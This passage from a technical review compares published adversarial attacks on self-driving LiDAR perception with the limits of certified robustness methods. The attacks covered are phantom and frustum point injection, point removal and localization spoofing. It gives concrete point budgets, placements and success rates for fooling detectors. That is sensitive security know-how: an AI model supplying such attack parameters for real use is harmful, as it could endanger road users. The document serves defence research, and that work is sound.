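The geometric formula from the first section gives the number of points these objects return. At KITTI's spacing of 0.2 by 0.4 degrees, a roof object 0.7 m wide and 0.5 m high covers about 10 columns and 3.6 rows at 20 m, so it returns about 36 points. At 10 m it returns four times as many, about 140.

The object that Tu and colleagues simulated may have been up to twice as wide and tall as Zhu and colleagues assumed. Tu and colleagues scaled a unit sphere by 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 m. Zhu and colleagues treated these numbers as the full dimensions, but Cheng and colleagues describe them as setting the radius. Tu and colleagues' formula for the corner points supports the radius reading, since it lets each point lie up to 0.7 m from the centre horizontally and 0.5 m vertically. The object could then be 1.4 m wide and 1 m high.

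The table gives estimates for both readings and for several other objects. The estimates assume a sensor 1.73 m above the road, as in KITTI, and a car roof at 1.5 m. The highest beam points 2 degrees upwards, so at 10 m the top of a tall object on the roof is out of view.

| Object | Surface facing the sensor | Points at 10 m | Points at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof object, smaller reading | 0.7 × 0.5 m | 140 | 36 |
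| Roof object, larger reading | 1.4 × 1.0 m | 330 | 130 |
| Ball of 0.4 m radius on the roof | 0.50 m² | 160 | 52 |
| Cube of 50 cm, or a cone 1 m high | 0.25 m² | 100 | 26 |
| Cube of 75 cm | 0.56 m² | 230 | 58 |
| Toy car from behind | 0.42 m² | 170 | 43 |
| Real car from behind | 1.8 × 1.5 m | 1,100 | 280 |

The object also hides whatever is behind it. If a wall stands behind the roof object at 20 m, the scan gains 36 points on the object and loses 36 on the wall. Replacing a wall point with an object point counts as one change, so the perturbation size is still 36. The car loses almost no points, because its roof is at such a shallow angle to the sensor's beams that hardly any land there.

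Simulations have not always removed the background points that a placed object would hide from a real sensor. Tu and colleagues kept all the original points and only added new ones, while Cao, Xiao and colleagues removed the points behind their object.

By point count alone, a certificate for a dense benchmark cloud covers the smaller roof object's 36 points at 20 m. PointGuard's certified accuracy on ModelNet40 is 73.4% for 36 added points, and PointCert's is at least 79%. If all 36 count as modifications, PointGuard still certifies at least 64.3% of the clouds and PointCert 79%. At 10 m, the object's 140 points exceed every certified limit at the published settings except PointCert's limit of 200 added points.

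For a car with 280 points, PointGuard can certify at most 12 added points and PointCert at most 5. The roof object adds three times PointGuard's limit and seven times PointCert's. Moving closer does not help, because the object's surface is 13% of the car's back at any distance, while PointGuard tolerates additions of about 4% and PointCert, with 25 points per group, about 2%. To stay within PointGuard's limit, the object could be no larger than about 34 cm square, so the certificate might cover a small bag but not a couch.

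Drones are small enough to come close to the limits, adding 6 to 10 points in total in the real test. The sensor's 64 beams covered 45 degrees. If its horizontal spacing was also about 0.2 degrees, a car at 20 m would have returned about 160 points, for which PointGuard's ceiling is 6 added points. On KITTI, two clusters of four points would fall within the ceiling for any car up to about 24 m away.

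The drones were above the car, outside its bounding box. The detector missed the car, but a classifier given only the points inside that box would receive the same points as before the attack and would still label them "car", with or without a certificate.

### What the right answer is after the scene has changed

For a laser attack, a certificate should guarantee an unchanged label, because the false points do not alter the road. A placed object does alter it, so the original label may no longer be correct, depending on what the attacker placed and where.

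A car with a box on its roof is still a car, so the detector should still report it, and the defender wants a guarantee that the label "car" cannot change. The correct size is less clear. If the cargo counts as part of the vehicle, a car 1.5 m high with a 0.5 m box on top is now 2 m high.

This affects how researchers score the attack. The old 1.5 m box and the new 2 m box overlap by 0.75, which passes the usual threshold of 0.7. With cargo 1 m high, the overlap falls to 0.6, so a detector that extends its box to include the cargo counts as having missed the car. This may partly explain an odd result from Cheng and colleagues, in which a plain sphere on the roof reduced PointPillars' precision by 7% when they compared the boxes from above, but by 26% when they compared them in three dimensions. Some of the detections counted as errors could be reasonable boxes for a taller vehicle.

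If a board is placed beside a car, the detector should still report the car exactly as before, and it should also report the board if a vehicle might hit it. The guarantee therefore has to cover only the car, because a guarantee that the whole list of detected objects stays the same would leave the board unreported.

Benchmarks partly hide this problem because a detector with classes only for cars, pedestrians and cyclists isn't penalized for missing a board. Software that only groups neighbouring points, as Autoware did in the laser test, would report the board without having to classify it.

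The car-shaped sculpture is the hardest of the three. If someone leaves a full-size one on an empty road, the correct answer must change because there is now a solid object there. The label "car" is strictly wrong and could mislead software that predicts whether the object will drive off, but it is right for the decision to brake. If the shape is accurate, a classifier that receives only the positions of the points cannot distinguish the sculpture from a real car.

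The toy car that Cao, Wang and colleagues tested is a smaller version of this case. It was big enough for a child to sit in, and the networks detected the unmodified toy in all the scenes the researchers selected. Nobody would want a certificate that made the networks ignore it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that some detectors mistake roadside objects for vehicles from certain angles, so even ordinary street furniture can raise the question.

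### An unchanged answer can be the error

Unlike the usual attack, one that uses an object built to be overlooked succeeds when the detector's output stays the same. The detector reports nothing when the road is empty, and it still reports nothing after an attacker puts a reshaped cone in the lane.

One could instead take an ordinary cone as the clean case and require the reshaped cone to get the same answer. This is reasonable, but counting modified points is a poor way to enforce it. A cone 1 m high returns about 210 points at 7 m. Reshaping its surface moves nearly all of them, though only by a few centimetres, so the perturbation size is close to 210. That exceeds even PointCert's ceiling for a dense cloud, and is far above 105, the most modifications any method could certify for two differently labelled objects of that size.

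Extending point-count certificates from single objects to whole scenes could also guarantee that a detector misses real objects. Suppose a detector is proven to keep reporting an empty stretch of road as empty however an attacker changes up to 50 points. A real pedestrian who steps onto that road also changes the point cloud. With KITTI's sensor, a pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 1.7 m tall returns fewer than 50 points beyond about 29 m. The proof would then guarantee that the detector misses every such pedestrian beyond that distance, and every car seen from behind beyond about 47 m.

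If a laser phantom and a real object produce the same points, any detector that uses only those points must give the same output for both, however good its classifier is. A detector guaranteed to ignore phantoms of up to t points is therefore also guaranteed to miss real objects of up to t points. To tell them apart, the vehicle needs other information, such as a camera image or scans from other positions.

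The conflict does not arise for a car that the detector has already found, because a detector proven to keep reporting that car, whatever else appears nearby, can still report new objects. This is the guarantee worth having against roof objects, drones and boards, although today's certificates cover too few points for most of these objects and apply to classifiers rather than detectors.

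## How few points are enough to fool a detector

Some of the laser attacks described earlier produced thousands of false points, but an attacker seldom needs that many. Zhu and colleagues hid a real car with two drones that returned only 6 to 10 points in total. A certificate that covered that many points would be useful even though a laser can inject far more, because it would rule out the attacks that take the least equipment. To return 100 points, a drone would have to be much bigger or much closer to the sensor.

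If adding 20 points makes a detector miss a car, no correct certificate can guarantee that the detector will find that car whatever 20 points an attacker adds. This limit applies only to the attacked network, and a voting method built on top of it may do better. Tan and Kotthaus (2023), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, fooled popular classifiers that lacked such protection, with a high success rate, by shifting a single point.

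### Phantoms in line with a real car

When Sun and colleagues simulated phantoms on an open road, the success rate rose only slightly beyond 60 points and levelled off near 85% above 80 points.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated this attack in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* and again found high success rates with 60 or more points on three LiDAR detectors. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four detectors that also used a camera, because the camera image showed no car where the false points were. The result for the fourth, EPNet, is weak evidence either way, since nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

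The researchers then found an attack that works even when the detector also uses a camera. A camera measures the direction of an object but not its distance, so a car in the image could be anywhere inside a pyramid, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance. A frustum attack places false points in front of or behind a real car, inside its frustum, so that they appear consistent with the image.

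Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, using KITTI scans. They varied the number of points from 2 to 200 and the position from 10 m in front of the real car to 30 m behind it. When the real car was 15 to 60 m away, at least one combination of point count and position produced a phantom in nearly 100% of cases for six detectors. The seventh was harder to fool only between 40 and 60 m. Sixty points were enough to nearly match these rates. The smallest number that worked averaged fewer than 20 for nearly all detectors and distances, and sometimes two points were enough.

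These figures describe the best of many attempts, and a single attempt succeeds less often. But a certificate has to hold for every placement, so the best attempt is the right comparison. Some of the two-point successes, particularly with EPNet, may be false detections that would have occurred anyway.

A random cluster of points, spread by about half a metre sideways and less in the other directions, worked nearly as well as points arranged in the outline of a partly hidden car. Hallyburton and colleagues point out that earlier attacks had needed either access to the network's internals or points carefully placed in the outline of a real vehicle. The real car in the same direction may explain why a random cluster fools detectors that use a camera, but the frustum attack also worked on LiDAR-only detectors.

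In one example, adding 20 random points 7 m behind a car with 238 LiDAR points made the detector Frustum PointNet report the car there instead of at its real position. Frustum PointNet allows only one 3D box for each car in the camera image, so the false box replaced the correct one.

Small numbers of points also worked over several scans. A tracking program accepted eight of ten false detections, each made with 65 points, and predicted a collision about a second later. In another simulation, 60 points in each of five scans made the car ahead appear to be accelerating away. Hallyburton and colleagues also used a laser to move false points back and forth behind a real car, but the sensor was stationary.

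### Five to forty points beside the target

*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) went further by optimising the points for each target. It starts with random sets of points within 0.2 m of an object and simulates what a LiDAR would record from a small physical object shaped like each set. It then checks the detector's confidence scores, keeps the most damaging sets, and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. The attacker needs the detector's scores but doesn't need to know how it works. With 20 sets per generation and up to 1,000 generations, one attack can take about 20,000 trials.

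The table gives the success rates for cars in KITTI. Each range runs from fully visible cars, which are the hardest to attack, to heavily occluded ones.

| Added points | PointRCNN | PointPillars | PV-RCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% to 89% | 44% to 78% | 23% to 58% |
| 10 | 83% to 95% | 82% to 92% | 55% to 89% |
| 20 | 90% to 98% | 93% to 100% | 64% to 93% |
| 40 | 98% to 100% | 99% to 100% | 80% to 96% |

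Chen and colleagues express these budgets as shares of the whole scan, of which 20 points are only 0.03% to 0.12%. But for a car with 280 points, 20 more are a 7% increase. Taken at face value, the results mean that a certificate against 20 added points could hold for at most 7% of the fully visible cars with this version of PointPillars.

Two later studies obtained much weaker results with the same attack. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for testing detectors, reports that 20 points near each target reduced the mean average precision of the detector SECOND on KITTI by a quarter, from 70.4 to 52.5. The search had at most 1,000 trials per target. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) reports typical losses below 2.6% on nuScenes and Waymo.

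The results conflict most for PointPillars on nuScenes, where Chen and colleagues report a 95% success rate against fully visible cars with 20 points, while Chandorkar and colleagues measured no loss of precision for cars. Part of the gap could arise because Chandorkar and colleagues excluded objects that the detector already missed in the clean scan, arguing that including them inflates success rates. But Chen and colleagues' detectors misidentified only 1% to 13% of objects without an attack, so this exclusion cannot explain most of the gap. A shorter search or a less closely tailored pattern might. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that a "universal noise pattern" does not easily fool these detectors, whereas the original attack fits its points to one object at a time. The 20-point figure is therefore best read as what a long search can achieve, and the result from *LiDAR-SHIELD* is probably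 closer to what an attacker with limited trials should expect.

Chen and colleagues tested physical attacks with printed objects no more than 20 cm across. Indoors, these caused errors in 75% to 90% of cases, compared with 0% to 15% for a flowerpot or a box. Outdoors, an object beside a bicycle 6.7 m from the sensor succeeded more than 85% of the time as long as the distance changed by less than about half a metre. In simulation, turning the object by more than 10 degrees made the attack much less successful.

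Objects this small are a short-range threat. The geometric formula gives about 37 points per object for KITTI's sensor at 6.7 m, 20 at 9 m and only 4 at 20 m.

### Phantoms on Waymo roads

The *ATLAS* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests nine newer detectors without fitting the points to any of them. It uses 195 drives from Waymo, each about 20 seconds long, and switches the attack on and off every 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds. The twelve attacked versions of these drives together contain more than 460,000 scans.

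For an injection, the simulation copies the points of a real vehicle from one drive into another, placing them 15 to 20 m ahead of the victim's car and up to 3 m to the side. Where false points and real surfaces overlap in the sensor's view, the nearer one hides the other, although a real laser can also replace returns from nearer surfaces. The phantom vehicle either moves with the victim's car or stays at a fixed place on the road.

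To model a removal attack, the simulation deletes points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide. It uses the removal rates that Sato and colleagues measured on the AT128, so the two widest sectors keep about 10% of their points.

The table shows the success rates for phantoms fixed to the road and for two widths of removal. The clean score is the detector's mean average precision without an attack.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean score | Phantom, 100–200 points | Phantom, 300–500 | Phantom, 500–1,000 | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
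|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 16% | 30% | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, with camera | 1 | 68.6 | 20% | 36% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 14% | 26% | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 18% | 31% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 18% | 33% | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 18% | 36% | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 19% | 41% | 46% | 100% | 53% |
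| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 23% | 49% | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 21% | 44% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

At the smallest budget, the phantoms succeeded in 14% to 23% of cases, far less often than the 60-point attacks above. One reason is that only the largest budget gives the phantom a realistic number of points for its distance. By geometric estimate, a real car returns about 510 points to Waymo's main sensor at 20 m and 900 at 15 m. It would return only 100 to 200 points if it were 32 to 45 m away.

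The scoring also differs. Zhang and colleagues tried one random placement and required an overlap of 0.7 with the intended box, whereas Hallyburton and colleagues searched for the best placement. The lower rates in *ATLAS* therefore do not show that the newer detectors need more points.

Phantoms that travelled with the victim's car succeeded less often, in 7% to 14% of cases at the smallest budget and 10% to 39% at the largest. This may be because a phantom fixed to the road is 15 to 20 m away only at the end of each attack. Earlier in the approach it is farther away, and at that distance the same number of points makes a more convincing car.

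Adding a camera did not help LoGoNet, even though nothing in its images matched the phantom. LoGoNet uses the image to enrich the LiDAR data and does not check whether the two agree. Hallyburton and colleagues found low success rates for simple attacks on camera-LiDAR detectors, but the LoGoNet result shows that this does not hold for every way of combining the sensors.

### Why better detectors were worse at rejecting phantoms

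Across the nine detectors, those that resisted removal well tended to be vulnerable to injection. A straight line through their average ranks explains 87% of the variation. Zhang and colleagues also found that detectors that scored higher on clean data were generally among those that resisted removal well.

One proposed reason that a few points can fool a detector is a common training method that copies recorded objects into other scans to give the network more examples. Like injected points, the copies can include points that a real sensor could not see because something blocks its view. A network trained on them may learn to accept objects that do not fit the scene.

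To test this, they added a module to PHiM that predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied and filters out points that do not fit. In this test, which used only a twentieth of the training data, the clean score rose from 49.0 to 54.3. On average, removal attacks succeeded about two percentage points less often, but injection attacks succeeded about two points more often. These results are consistent with their explanation but do not establish it, because they did not retrain any detector without the copied objects.

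A simpler explanation is that good detectors can recognise a car from few points. This helps them find a real car when an attacker has removed most of its points, but it also makes them more likely to report a phantom car, which in *ATLAS* consists of points recorded from a real vehicle.

The results also divide more clearly by the number of scans a detector uses than by its clean score. All four detectors that use several scans were more vulnerable to the largest phantoms than the five that use one, but they withstood the widest removal better. DSVT, a single-scan detector, has a much higher clean score than CenterPoint-4f but was less vulnerable to phantoms. MSF-4f, MSF-8f and PTT all take their initial proposals from CenterPoint-4f, so the four multi-scan detectors are not independent cases. With so few separate designs, the trade-off might not hold for other detectors.

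*ATLAS* simulates all of its attacks. It places false points without the errors that Sato and colleagues measured, and it applies removal rates from one sensor to data from another. It also counts removal attempts only in scans where the simulated laser fired, so the 94% to 100% figure at 20 degrees excludes missed triggers. Zhang and colleagues leave tests with real lasers to future work.

### Attackers who can see inside the network

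The most damaging results in the 2026 robustness studies assume white-box access, meaning the attacker can compute how each change to the input affects the network's output. This requires a copy of the network, which a roadside attacker would not normally have.

With this access, Gkillas and colleagues injected 300 points into KITTI scans. SECOND kept 65% to 72% of its clean precision and PointPillars kept 76% to 88%. The search without such access, using 20 points per target, left SECOND with 75%, so knowing the network's internals helped surprisingly little here. The difference in budgets is smaller than it looks, because the second attack would add 80 points to a scan with four targets.

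Shifting points did more harm. When every point could move by up to 10 cm, PointPillars kept only 11% of its clean precision on KITTI. We can infer little from this about a roadside laser, whose individual points already miss their intended distance by about 10 cm. A point-count certificate also could not cover the shifting attack, because the attack changes every point.

Chandorkar and colleagues used four white-box attacks on two older detectors and two newer ones. On nuScenes, adding points cut the average precision for cars by 85% with PointPillars but by only 4% with CenterPoint. Shifting points cut it by 10% with PointPillars and 66% with CenterPoint. Of the newer detectors, PillarNeSt lost 32% to added points and FocalFormer3D lost 39% to shifted ones. No single number of points is therefore enough to fool detectors in general, and a test with one type of change can make a fragile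 detector look safe.

Attackers may not need a copy of the victim's network. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) calculated which parts of a car matter most to a detector and averaged the results over thousands of scans. The resulting maps also worked for other detectors and datasets. For cars 5 to 8 m away, the most important parts were mainly the edges and corners.

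### Hiding a car by deletion

You et al. used these maps to choose which points to disturb. They divided each car and its surroundings into vertical slices one degree wide. On KITTI, disturbing the 30 most important slices reduced PointPillars' recall, the share of real cars it finds, to zero. When the slices were chosen at random, it took 50.

The attack is more efficient, but it still removes many points. If the car's points were spread evenly over 50 slices, 30 slices would contain 60% of them, or about 1,200 of the 2,000 points on a nearby car. PointGuard can certify robustness to the loss of about 30%. The experiment was also digital, and a real laser would have to switch between narrow slices as the sensor turned.

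Random deletion has to remove even more points to fool a detector. In *ATLAS*, PTT still found half of the cars after 90% of the points in the sector were removed. Detectors without a certificate can therefore probably already withstand the random loss of 30% of a car's points, so the benefit of a deletion certificate is that it covers losses an attacker chooses.

Combining several scans gives a detector little protection once an attack lasts across them. Removing points in a 40-degree sector from only the latest of CenterPoint-4f's four scans hid 47% of the targets, and removing them from all four hid about 90%. One clean scan then lowered the attack's success rate to about 15%, even though the other three scans in memory were still missing points.

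### Where needed and certified numbers meet

The smallest effective attacks add 5 to 60 points, which is within the range of the published certificates. Whether a certificate could cover them on the road depends on how many points the object has. The table shows the minimum number of points for PointGuard with 16 points per vote and a perfect classifier. The distances are for the back of a car in KITTI, and both columns are calculated rather than measured.

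| Added points | Attack that used about this many | Points the object needs | Car no farther than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Smallest budget of Chen and colleagues | 120 | 30 m |
| 10 | Two drones of Zhu and colleagues | 230 | 22 m |
| 20 | Chen and colleagues; Gkillas and colleagues | 460 | 16 m |
| 60 | Sun and colleagues | 1,360 | 9 m |
| 200 | Top of the smallest budget in *ATLAS* | 4,500 | 5 m |

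The margins are smaller with a realistic classifier. If subsamples of a car were as easy to classify as subsamples of ModelNet40 objects, PointGuard would certify about 73% of 280-point cars against 5 added points, fewer than 54% against 10, and none against 20. Even the 5-point guarantee would be useful, because Chen and colleagues report that 5 points hid 23% to 70% of fully visible cars from detectors without a guarantee.

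An attack can stay within the certified number of points and still fool a detector. In the example from Hallyburton and colleagues, 20 false points appeared 7 m behind a car with 238 points. If each one replaced a real return, the car lost 20 points, well below PointGuard's ceiling of about 70 deletions for such a cloud. A certified classifier given the remaining 218 points could provably still label them "car", but the detector reported the car 7 m from where it was.

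## Whether the certified statement applies to the attack

A certificate can cover enough points and still have no bearing on an attack. To apply a proof like that of Zhang, Jia and colleagues to a car on the road, one has to assume five things:

- There is a clean cloud, and it has a true label.
- The attacker changes at most t of its points.
- The software has correctly cut the object's points out of the scan.
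- The output that matters for driving is the class label.
- The certificate holds for this particular cloud, not just for most clouds in a test set.

The table checks five attacks against these assumptions, leaving out the last one, which depends on the individual cloud.

| Attack | Clean cloud with a label? | Changes within t? | Correct cut-out? | Is the label what matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
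| Phantom of 60 points on an empty road | No | Undefined | No | Yes |
| Car that loses all its points | Yes | No | No | No |
| Car that appears 5 m nearer | Yes | No | Yes, but in the wrong place | No |
| Five false points beside a visible car | Yes | Possible up to about 30 m | Usually | Mostly |
| Attack on the vehicle's estimate of its own position | A scan, but no label | No | Not needed | No |

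### Phantoms

If an attack creates a phantom of 60 false points on an open road, the scene without the attack has no object to cut out, so there is no original label for a certificate to preserve. Applying PointCert's formula to an empty cloud gives a certified perturbation size of zero, because every class has zero votes, and a single false point can decide the label.

Some phantoms include real points. In Cao and colleagues' example, 20 false points became part of an obstacle of 283 points, and the other 263 came from the road. One could treat those 263 points as the clean cloud and label them "road". But PointGuard can certify at most 11 added points for a cloud of that size (calculated), so the attack's 20 points would still exceed the limit.

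Having a certificate ready would also be impractical. The software singled out this patch of road only because of the false points, so it would have to classify every patch where a phantom might appear. An area 50 m long and 20 m wide holds about 140 car-sized patches, even without overlaps. At 10,000 classifier runs per patch, PointGuard would need 1.4 million runs per scan.

A phantom can itself receive a certificate. If the attacker accurately copies the visible surface of a real car, most subsamples will look like a car, and the phantom will get a large certified perturbation size. The certificate proves that changing a few more points would not alter the label "car", but it is not evidence that a car is there.

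### Missing and displaced cars

When a removal attack hides a car from the detector, a classifier that runs after the detector never receives the car's remaining points, even though the clean cloud exists and its label is "car". This can happen well before the last point disappears. The most resistant detector in *ATLAS* missed half the cars when about 10% of their points remained, which would be 28 points for a car with 280.

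An attacker could also make a car appear closer instead of hiding it. Suppose false returns make a car 20 m ahead appear at 15 m. The label "car" is still correct. But at 60 km/h, stopping within 20 m takes a deceleration of 6.9 m/s², while stopping within 15 m takes 9.3 m/s², which is close to what tyres can manage on dry asphalt. A following vehicle may be unable to brake that hard.

This attack changes all 280 points, far more than any certificate covers, but the classifier would probably still label the car correctly. False points can lie only on the sensor's rays, so the car also shrinks from 1.8 m to 1.35 m wide. Many classifiers rescale each cloud to a standard size before labelling it, which removes even this difference. A larger certificate would therefore not help, because it would protect the label, which this attack is unlikely to change.

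Making the car appear farther away is more dangerous than making it appear nearer. When they judge collision avoidance in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) accept any underestimate of an obstacle's distance but allow an overestimate of only 10 cm plus 5% of the distance, which is 1.1 m at 20 m. At that distance, a car that appears 5 m too near counts as detected and one 5 m too far counts as missed, although a classifier would label both "car".

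### A few false points beside a visible car

The assumptions best fit an attack that adds a few false points next to a visible car. The car has a clean point cloud and a true label, and the 5-point attacks of Chen and colleagues stay within PointGuard's ceiling for cars up to about 30 m away. The assumption about the cut-out is the least secure.

Suppose the five points lead the detector to draw its box half a metre too far to one side. The crop then loses about 78 of the car's 280 points and may gain the five false ones. By the reasoning in PointGuard's proof, even a perfect classifier can withstand 78 deletions only if the attacker adds no more than 4 points (calculated). Although the attacker added only five points, a certificate for five added points no longer applies, because the crop has also lost points. A wider crop would make this less likely, but it would also include more of the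 background, where the attacker can change points too.

### What the software can verify on the road

PointCert's certified accuracy is 79% at 50 changed points, so about a fifth of the test clouds have no guarantee against that many changes. The software has to compute the certified perturbation size for a particular car from the attacked cloud, because it doesn't have the original.

PointCert's guarantee for mixed changes is still useful here because the perturbation size between two clouds is the same in both directions. If the received cloud has a certified size of 30, every cloud within 30 changes of it gets the same label, including the clean cloud if the attacker changed no more than 30 points.

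The attacker can reduce the certified size of the received cloud, but each changed point lowers it by at most one. A clean cloud certified for 100 changes is still certified for at least 50 after an attacker has changed 50 points. With 400 groups, 50 changes is therefore the largest attack for which the software could always confirm the label, half of PointCert's ceiling. For the 280-point car with 11 groups, the number falls from 2 to 1. (These limits are calculated from the published formula.)

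### Attacks on the vehicle's own position

Self-driving vehicles also use LiDAR to locate themselves. In a process called scan matching, they compare each scan with a map or with earlier scans and look for the shift and rotation that fit best. The output is a position and a heading, so there is no class label to certify.

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked three popular localization programs on a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c sensor. The table gives the position errors they caused by removing points or injecting a false wall.

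| Program | Removal | False wall |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

An error of 0.29 m is enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road, and 0.74 m is enough on a highway. But the test vehicle used only LiDAR, and the researchers limited the sensor's range to 50 m, which probably made the attack easier. The attack works best in open areas, where most of the useful landmarks may lie in one direction and a single laser can affect nearly all of them. In a street lined with buildings, scan matching can use the points that the laser does not reach.

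The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* overcomes this by moving the false wall towards and away from the sensor. In simulation, 87.2% of these attacks caused an error of at least 3 m, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. In an indoor test with a real laser, the success rate was nearly 100% for all three programs. Each of those rates comes from 100 runs of the software on recorded data, not from 100 separate attacks.

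The same paper proposes a defence that compares the LiDAR position with motion sensors, which the laser cannot affect, and switches to those sensors when the two disagree. In simulation, it caught 97% of the errors caused by attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The defence comes with no proof, and the researchers note that it is difficult to tune when the route is unknown.

A certificate for localization would have to limit the position error, for example to 0.29 m, under every attack that changes at most t points. The number of points would also be a problem, because the simulated attacks cover 80 degrees, or 22% of a full turn, and PointGuard can tolerate changes to only about 4% of a cloud.

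### Certifying the whole scan

One response to these difficulties is to certify the whole scan instead of single objects. A scan exists whether or not it contains a car, and no object has to be cut out of it. It also has so many points that a large attack changes only a small share of them. The table compares the 4,200 false points reported in *PLA-LiDAR* with the number of points in a full scan and on single cars.

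| Compared with | Number of points | Size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan cited by Bansal and colleagues | 169,600 | 2.5% |
| All directions of a 16-beam sensor | 28,800 | 15% |
| Car about 7 m ahead, KITTI sensor | 2,000 | 210% |
| Car at 20 m, KITTI sensor | 280 | 1,500% |
| Car at 40 m, KITTI sensor | 70 | 6,000% |

The figures above 100% mean that the attacker has enough points to replace every return from 15 cars at 20 m. The 4,200 points could not all land on one car if the sensor keeps one return per direction, as it normally does.

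The attack appears small enough for PointGuard to certify, but the certificate would protect only a label for the entire scan, such as "city street". With 16 points per vote, it could cover up to about 7,200 modified points in a cloud of 169,600 (calculated). A random subsample of 16 points has a 97% chance of containing none of the car's 280 points, so the vote cannot show whether the car is there.

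A better method could not avoid this problem, because the earlier argument about a hybrid of two objects also applies to scans. A scan with the car and the same scan without it differ in only about 280 directions, so no proof can guarantee the right answer for both against 140 modifications. This limit depends on the number of points on the car, not on the size of the rest of the scan.

### A label for every pixel

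In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) certify a whole scene by labelling each part of it. Their network takes a camera image and a LiDAR depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. It labels every camera pixel as free road or not, a task called road segmentation.

This removes two of the difficulties with phantoms. Each pixel has a true label with or without an attack, so an empty patch of road has a clean input and the label "free road". The software also doesn't have to cut anything out first.

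The method extends PointGuard's vote to two inputs. In the tests on KITTI, each image had 465,750 pixels (375 × 1,242). In each of 100 runs, the network received 9,000 random pixels from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image and labelled the whole scene. Each pixel was then given its most frequent label. The certificate guarantees that a pixel's label stays the same if an attacker changes up to a stated number of pixels in each image to any values.

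A changed depth pixel appears in 0.2% of the possible subsamples, compared with 1.9% for a changed camera pixel. Certification becomes impossible once more than half of the subsamples contain a changed pixel. For a perfect network with unlimited subsamples, the calculated certification limit is therefore about 320 changed pixels if only the depth image is altered, or 35 if only the camera image is altered. With only 100 subsamples, the limits are lower.

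The plots in the published version of *MMCert* cover up to 25 changed camera pixels, with up to four times as many changed depth pixels. The tests used 58 road scenes. MMCert did better than randomized ablation, an earlier method for single images, at every combination of changes, but the paper gives no KITTI score for any particular number of changed pixels.

A single false return may also change more than one pixel. KITTI's sensor measures about 119,000 directions per turn, and the camera covers roughly a quarter of the circle, so the depth image has about 16 pixels for each return. If the software fills the gaps by interpolation, one false return may change all 16. The 320-pixel limit would then correspond to only about 20 false returns, while a phantom car at 20 m would change about 4,500 pixels.

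The scores are averages over the image, so they can hide the most important failures. If a car fills 4,500 pixels, or 1% of the image, certified pixel accuracy could be 99% without a guarantee for any pixel on the car.

Wang, Fu and colleagues also describe how to apply their formulas to networks that label points in a point cloud instead of pixels in an image. If an attacker adds points, the formulas count every added point as an error in the worst case. The guarantee protects the labels of the original points, but the network can still label a phantom's points "car".

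### Guarantees for finding objects

No published certificate appears to guarantee a LiDAR detector's output against a stated number of added or deleted points. FreqCert, the 2025 method by Zhou and colleagues, still classifies objects that are already cut out of the scene. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) compares six LiDAR detectors under increasingly strong perturbations, but it measures their robustness by experiment rather than certifying it.

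*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does certify detection, for systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. For a scene with a vehicle ahead, it proves lower limits on the detector's confidence and on the overlap between the detected box and the true one. A guarantee that an attack cannot displace a detected car would need to cover these outputs. But the attacker in *COMMIT* rotates or shifts the real vehicle and does not add or remove points. The guarantee also assumes that there is a vehicle ahead, so it does not rule out phantoms.

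In 2022, Bansal and colleagues instead analysed Depth Clustering, an algorithm that detects obstacles without a neural network or class labels. They argue that a vehicle can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. The algorithm compares the slope between neighbouring points from the ground upwards and marks an obstacle where the slope changes sharply. Their basic proof shows that, on flat ground, it finds any upright obstacle hit by at least two beams, one above the other. Further results cover sloping surfaces, hills and measurement errors.

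In 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo, 7,565 obstacles posed a risk of collision, and an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate reference boxes and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no real misses. The result is encouraging, though it depends on their judgement of those 163 cases.

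The proof assumes that the sensor records a return from the first solid object each beam meets within range. Lasers that remove returns violate this assumption. Bansal and colleagues also exclude extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces, as well as rain and fog. A cone reshaped to fool a neural network still reflects light normally, so the guarantee covers it if it is tall and steep enough. The analysis deals only with missed obstacles, and a false wall would still make the vehicle brake.

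*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent guarantee of this kind. A neural network plans the driving while verified software, which uses the same obstacle detection, checks each proposed action. If an action is unsafe, the network can propose another. If that is unsafe too, the verified software takes over. An earlier version could respond only with a full stop. The guarantee covers the existence of obstacles, not their class, and holds only while the assumptions behind the obstacle detection are true.

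### From one scan to several seconds

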